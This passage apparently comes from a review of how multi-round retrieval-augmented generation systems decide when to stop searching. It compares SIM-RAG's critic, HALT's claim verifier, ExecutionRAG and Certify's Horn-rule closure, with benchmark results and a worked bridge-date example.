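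Some systems train a judge to decide when to stop searching. SIM-RAG (2025) uses a critic that assesses the question, the evidence so far and a provisional answer. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) connected SIM-RAG's released critic to Search-R1, an agent trained to search by reinforcement learning. On 200 questions, the critic made eight harmful changes and corrected no wrong answers. If each change had been equally likely to help or harm, all eight would be harmful only once in 256 tries.

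The paper treats this as exploratory, because the critic had learned from a different model and a different kind of search history. Like Self-RAG in medicine, the critic seems to transfer badly. The paper then trains a new critic on Search-R1's own search histories. The new critic outputs a yes or no and lists what is still missing.

#### Checking each step of the question

*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) checks each step separately. Before the search, the system writes a claim for each fact the question depends on. After each search, a small verifier compares every new sentence with every claim and labels the pair a match, a partial match or no match. The system keeps the best label for each claim and stops only when every claim has a match.

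The verifier was a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, and the agents used Qwen2.5 with 3 or 7 billion parameters. For each question, the agents searched a small pool of paragraphs that always included the evidence. The table shows the 3B agent's results with the best possible claims, taken from the benchmarks' annotations of the supporting facts.

| Benchmark | Searches, without HALT | Searches, with HALT | Exact match, without HALT | Exact match, with HALT |
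|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 5.52 | 3.46 | 18.4% | 19.9% |
| HotpotQA | 5.71 | 3.15 | 30.6% | 29.7% |
| MuSiQue | 5.56 | 4.47 | 8.3% | 8.6% |

HALT cut the number of searches by 20% to 45%, and accuracy hardly changed. On HotpotQA, though, Roh and Han couldn't rule out a loss of more than two points, the limit they had set in advance. The extra searches had mostly been a waste, but the passages they added can't have distracted this agent much, since removing them didn't noticeably improve its answers.

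The 7B agent had the opposite problem. It nearly always stopped by itself, but on 51% to 79% of the questions, depending on the benchmark, it did so before the verifier had matched every claim. On the 511 such questions from HotpotQA, Roh and Han made it continue until the claims matched or it had used up its eight searches. Exact match rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. This is some of the clearest evidence that checking support can improve answers, although extra searching alone might also have helped on some questions.

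A deployed system has no annotated claims. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote the claims from the question alone, they matched the annotated ones only moderately (F1 of 0.70 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 0.46 on HotpotQA), and HALT saved fewer searches than it did with annotated claims. With all of Wikipedia to search, HALT found enough support to stop on only 2.4% of the questions in Bamboogle, another multi-step benchmark, so it rarely stopped wrongly but also saved few searches.

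One reason is that a question may not state the steps needed to answer it. "When did the Millbrook bridge open?" suggests only one claim, that the bridge opened in a certain year. P3 and P4 would never match that claim, and the agent would keep searching for P2 until its budget ran out. HALT suits questions that state the steps, such as "Who designed the bridge that opened four years after the Millbrook tunnel?"

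#### Adding requirements during the search

ExecutionRAG, the system in *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026), avoids this problem by running an initial search before it lists the sub-questions, which it bases on both the question and the first passages. It marks a sub-question as answered only when a passage supports the answer, and it records that passage. It gives a full answer once every sub-question is answered, or a partial one if the search budget runs out.

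If the first search returns P3, the register can include "When did the tunnel open?", and searching for that should easily find P4. The retriever, the documents and the generator stay the same, so any new evidence comes from better queries. This fits Samuel and colleagues' finding that pipelines that wrote more of their own queries depended less on how well the retriever ranked passages for the original question.

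#### Deriving the answer

*Certify*, from *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026), goes back to the idea that evidence is enough when the answer follows from it. The system represents a question as Horn rules, which have the form "if these facts hold, then this one holds". It applies the rules to the facts stated in the passages, adds whatever follows, and repeats until nothing new appears. The evidence is sufficient if the resulting set, called the closure, contains the answer.

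For the Millbrook bridge, the rule would be that if the tunnel's year and the interval are known, the bridge's year is their sum. With P3 alone, the closure contains the interval but no year, so the system can identify the tunnel's year as the missing fact and search for it. Once the system retrieves P4, the closure contains 1931. The system then passes only the smallest sufficient set of evidence to the generator, so it leaves out P1. This is close to Cooper's minimal premise set from 1971, except that the system can also search for a missing premise.

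On three multi-step benchmarks (2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and HotpotQA), Certify's decisions were significantly more accurate than those of search agents, graph-based retrieval and models that judge sufficiency directly. The other systems ran with their default settings, so tuning them might narrow the gap.

Certify's logic can check only the facts the system extracts from the passages. If the system misreads "four years after" as "four years before", the closure will contain 1923 and the evidence will still count as sufficient. Adding a fact also never removes a conclusion from the closure. If P2 gave 1935, the rules would derive both 1931 and 1935, and the system would need a separate check to notice the conflict.
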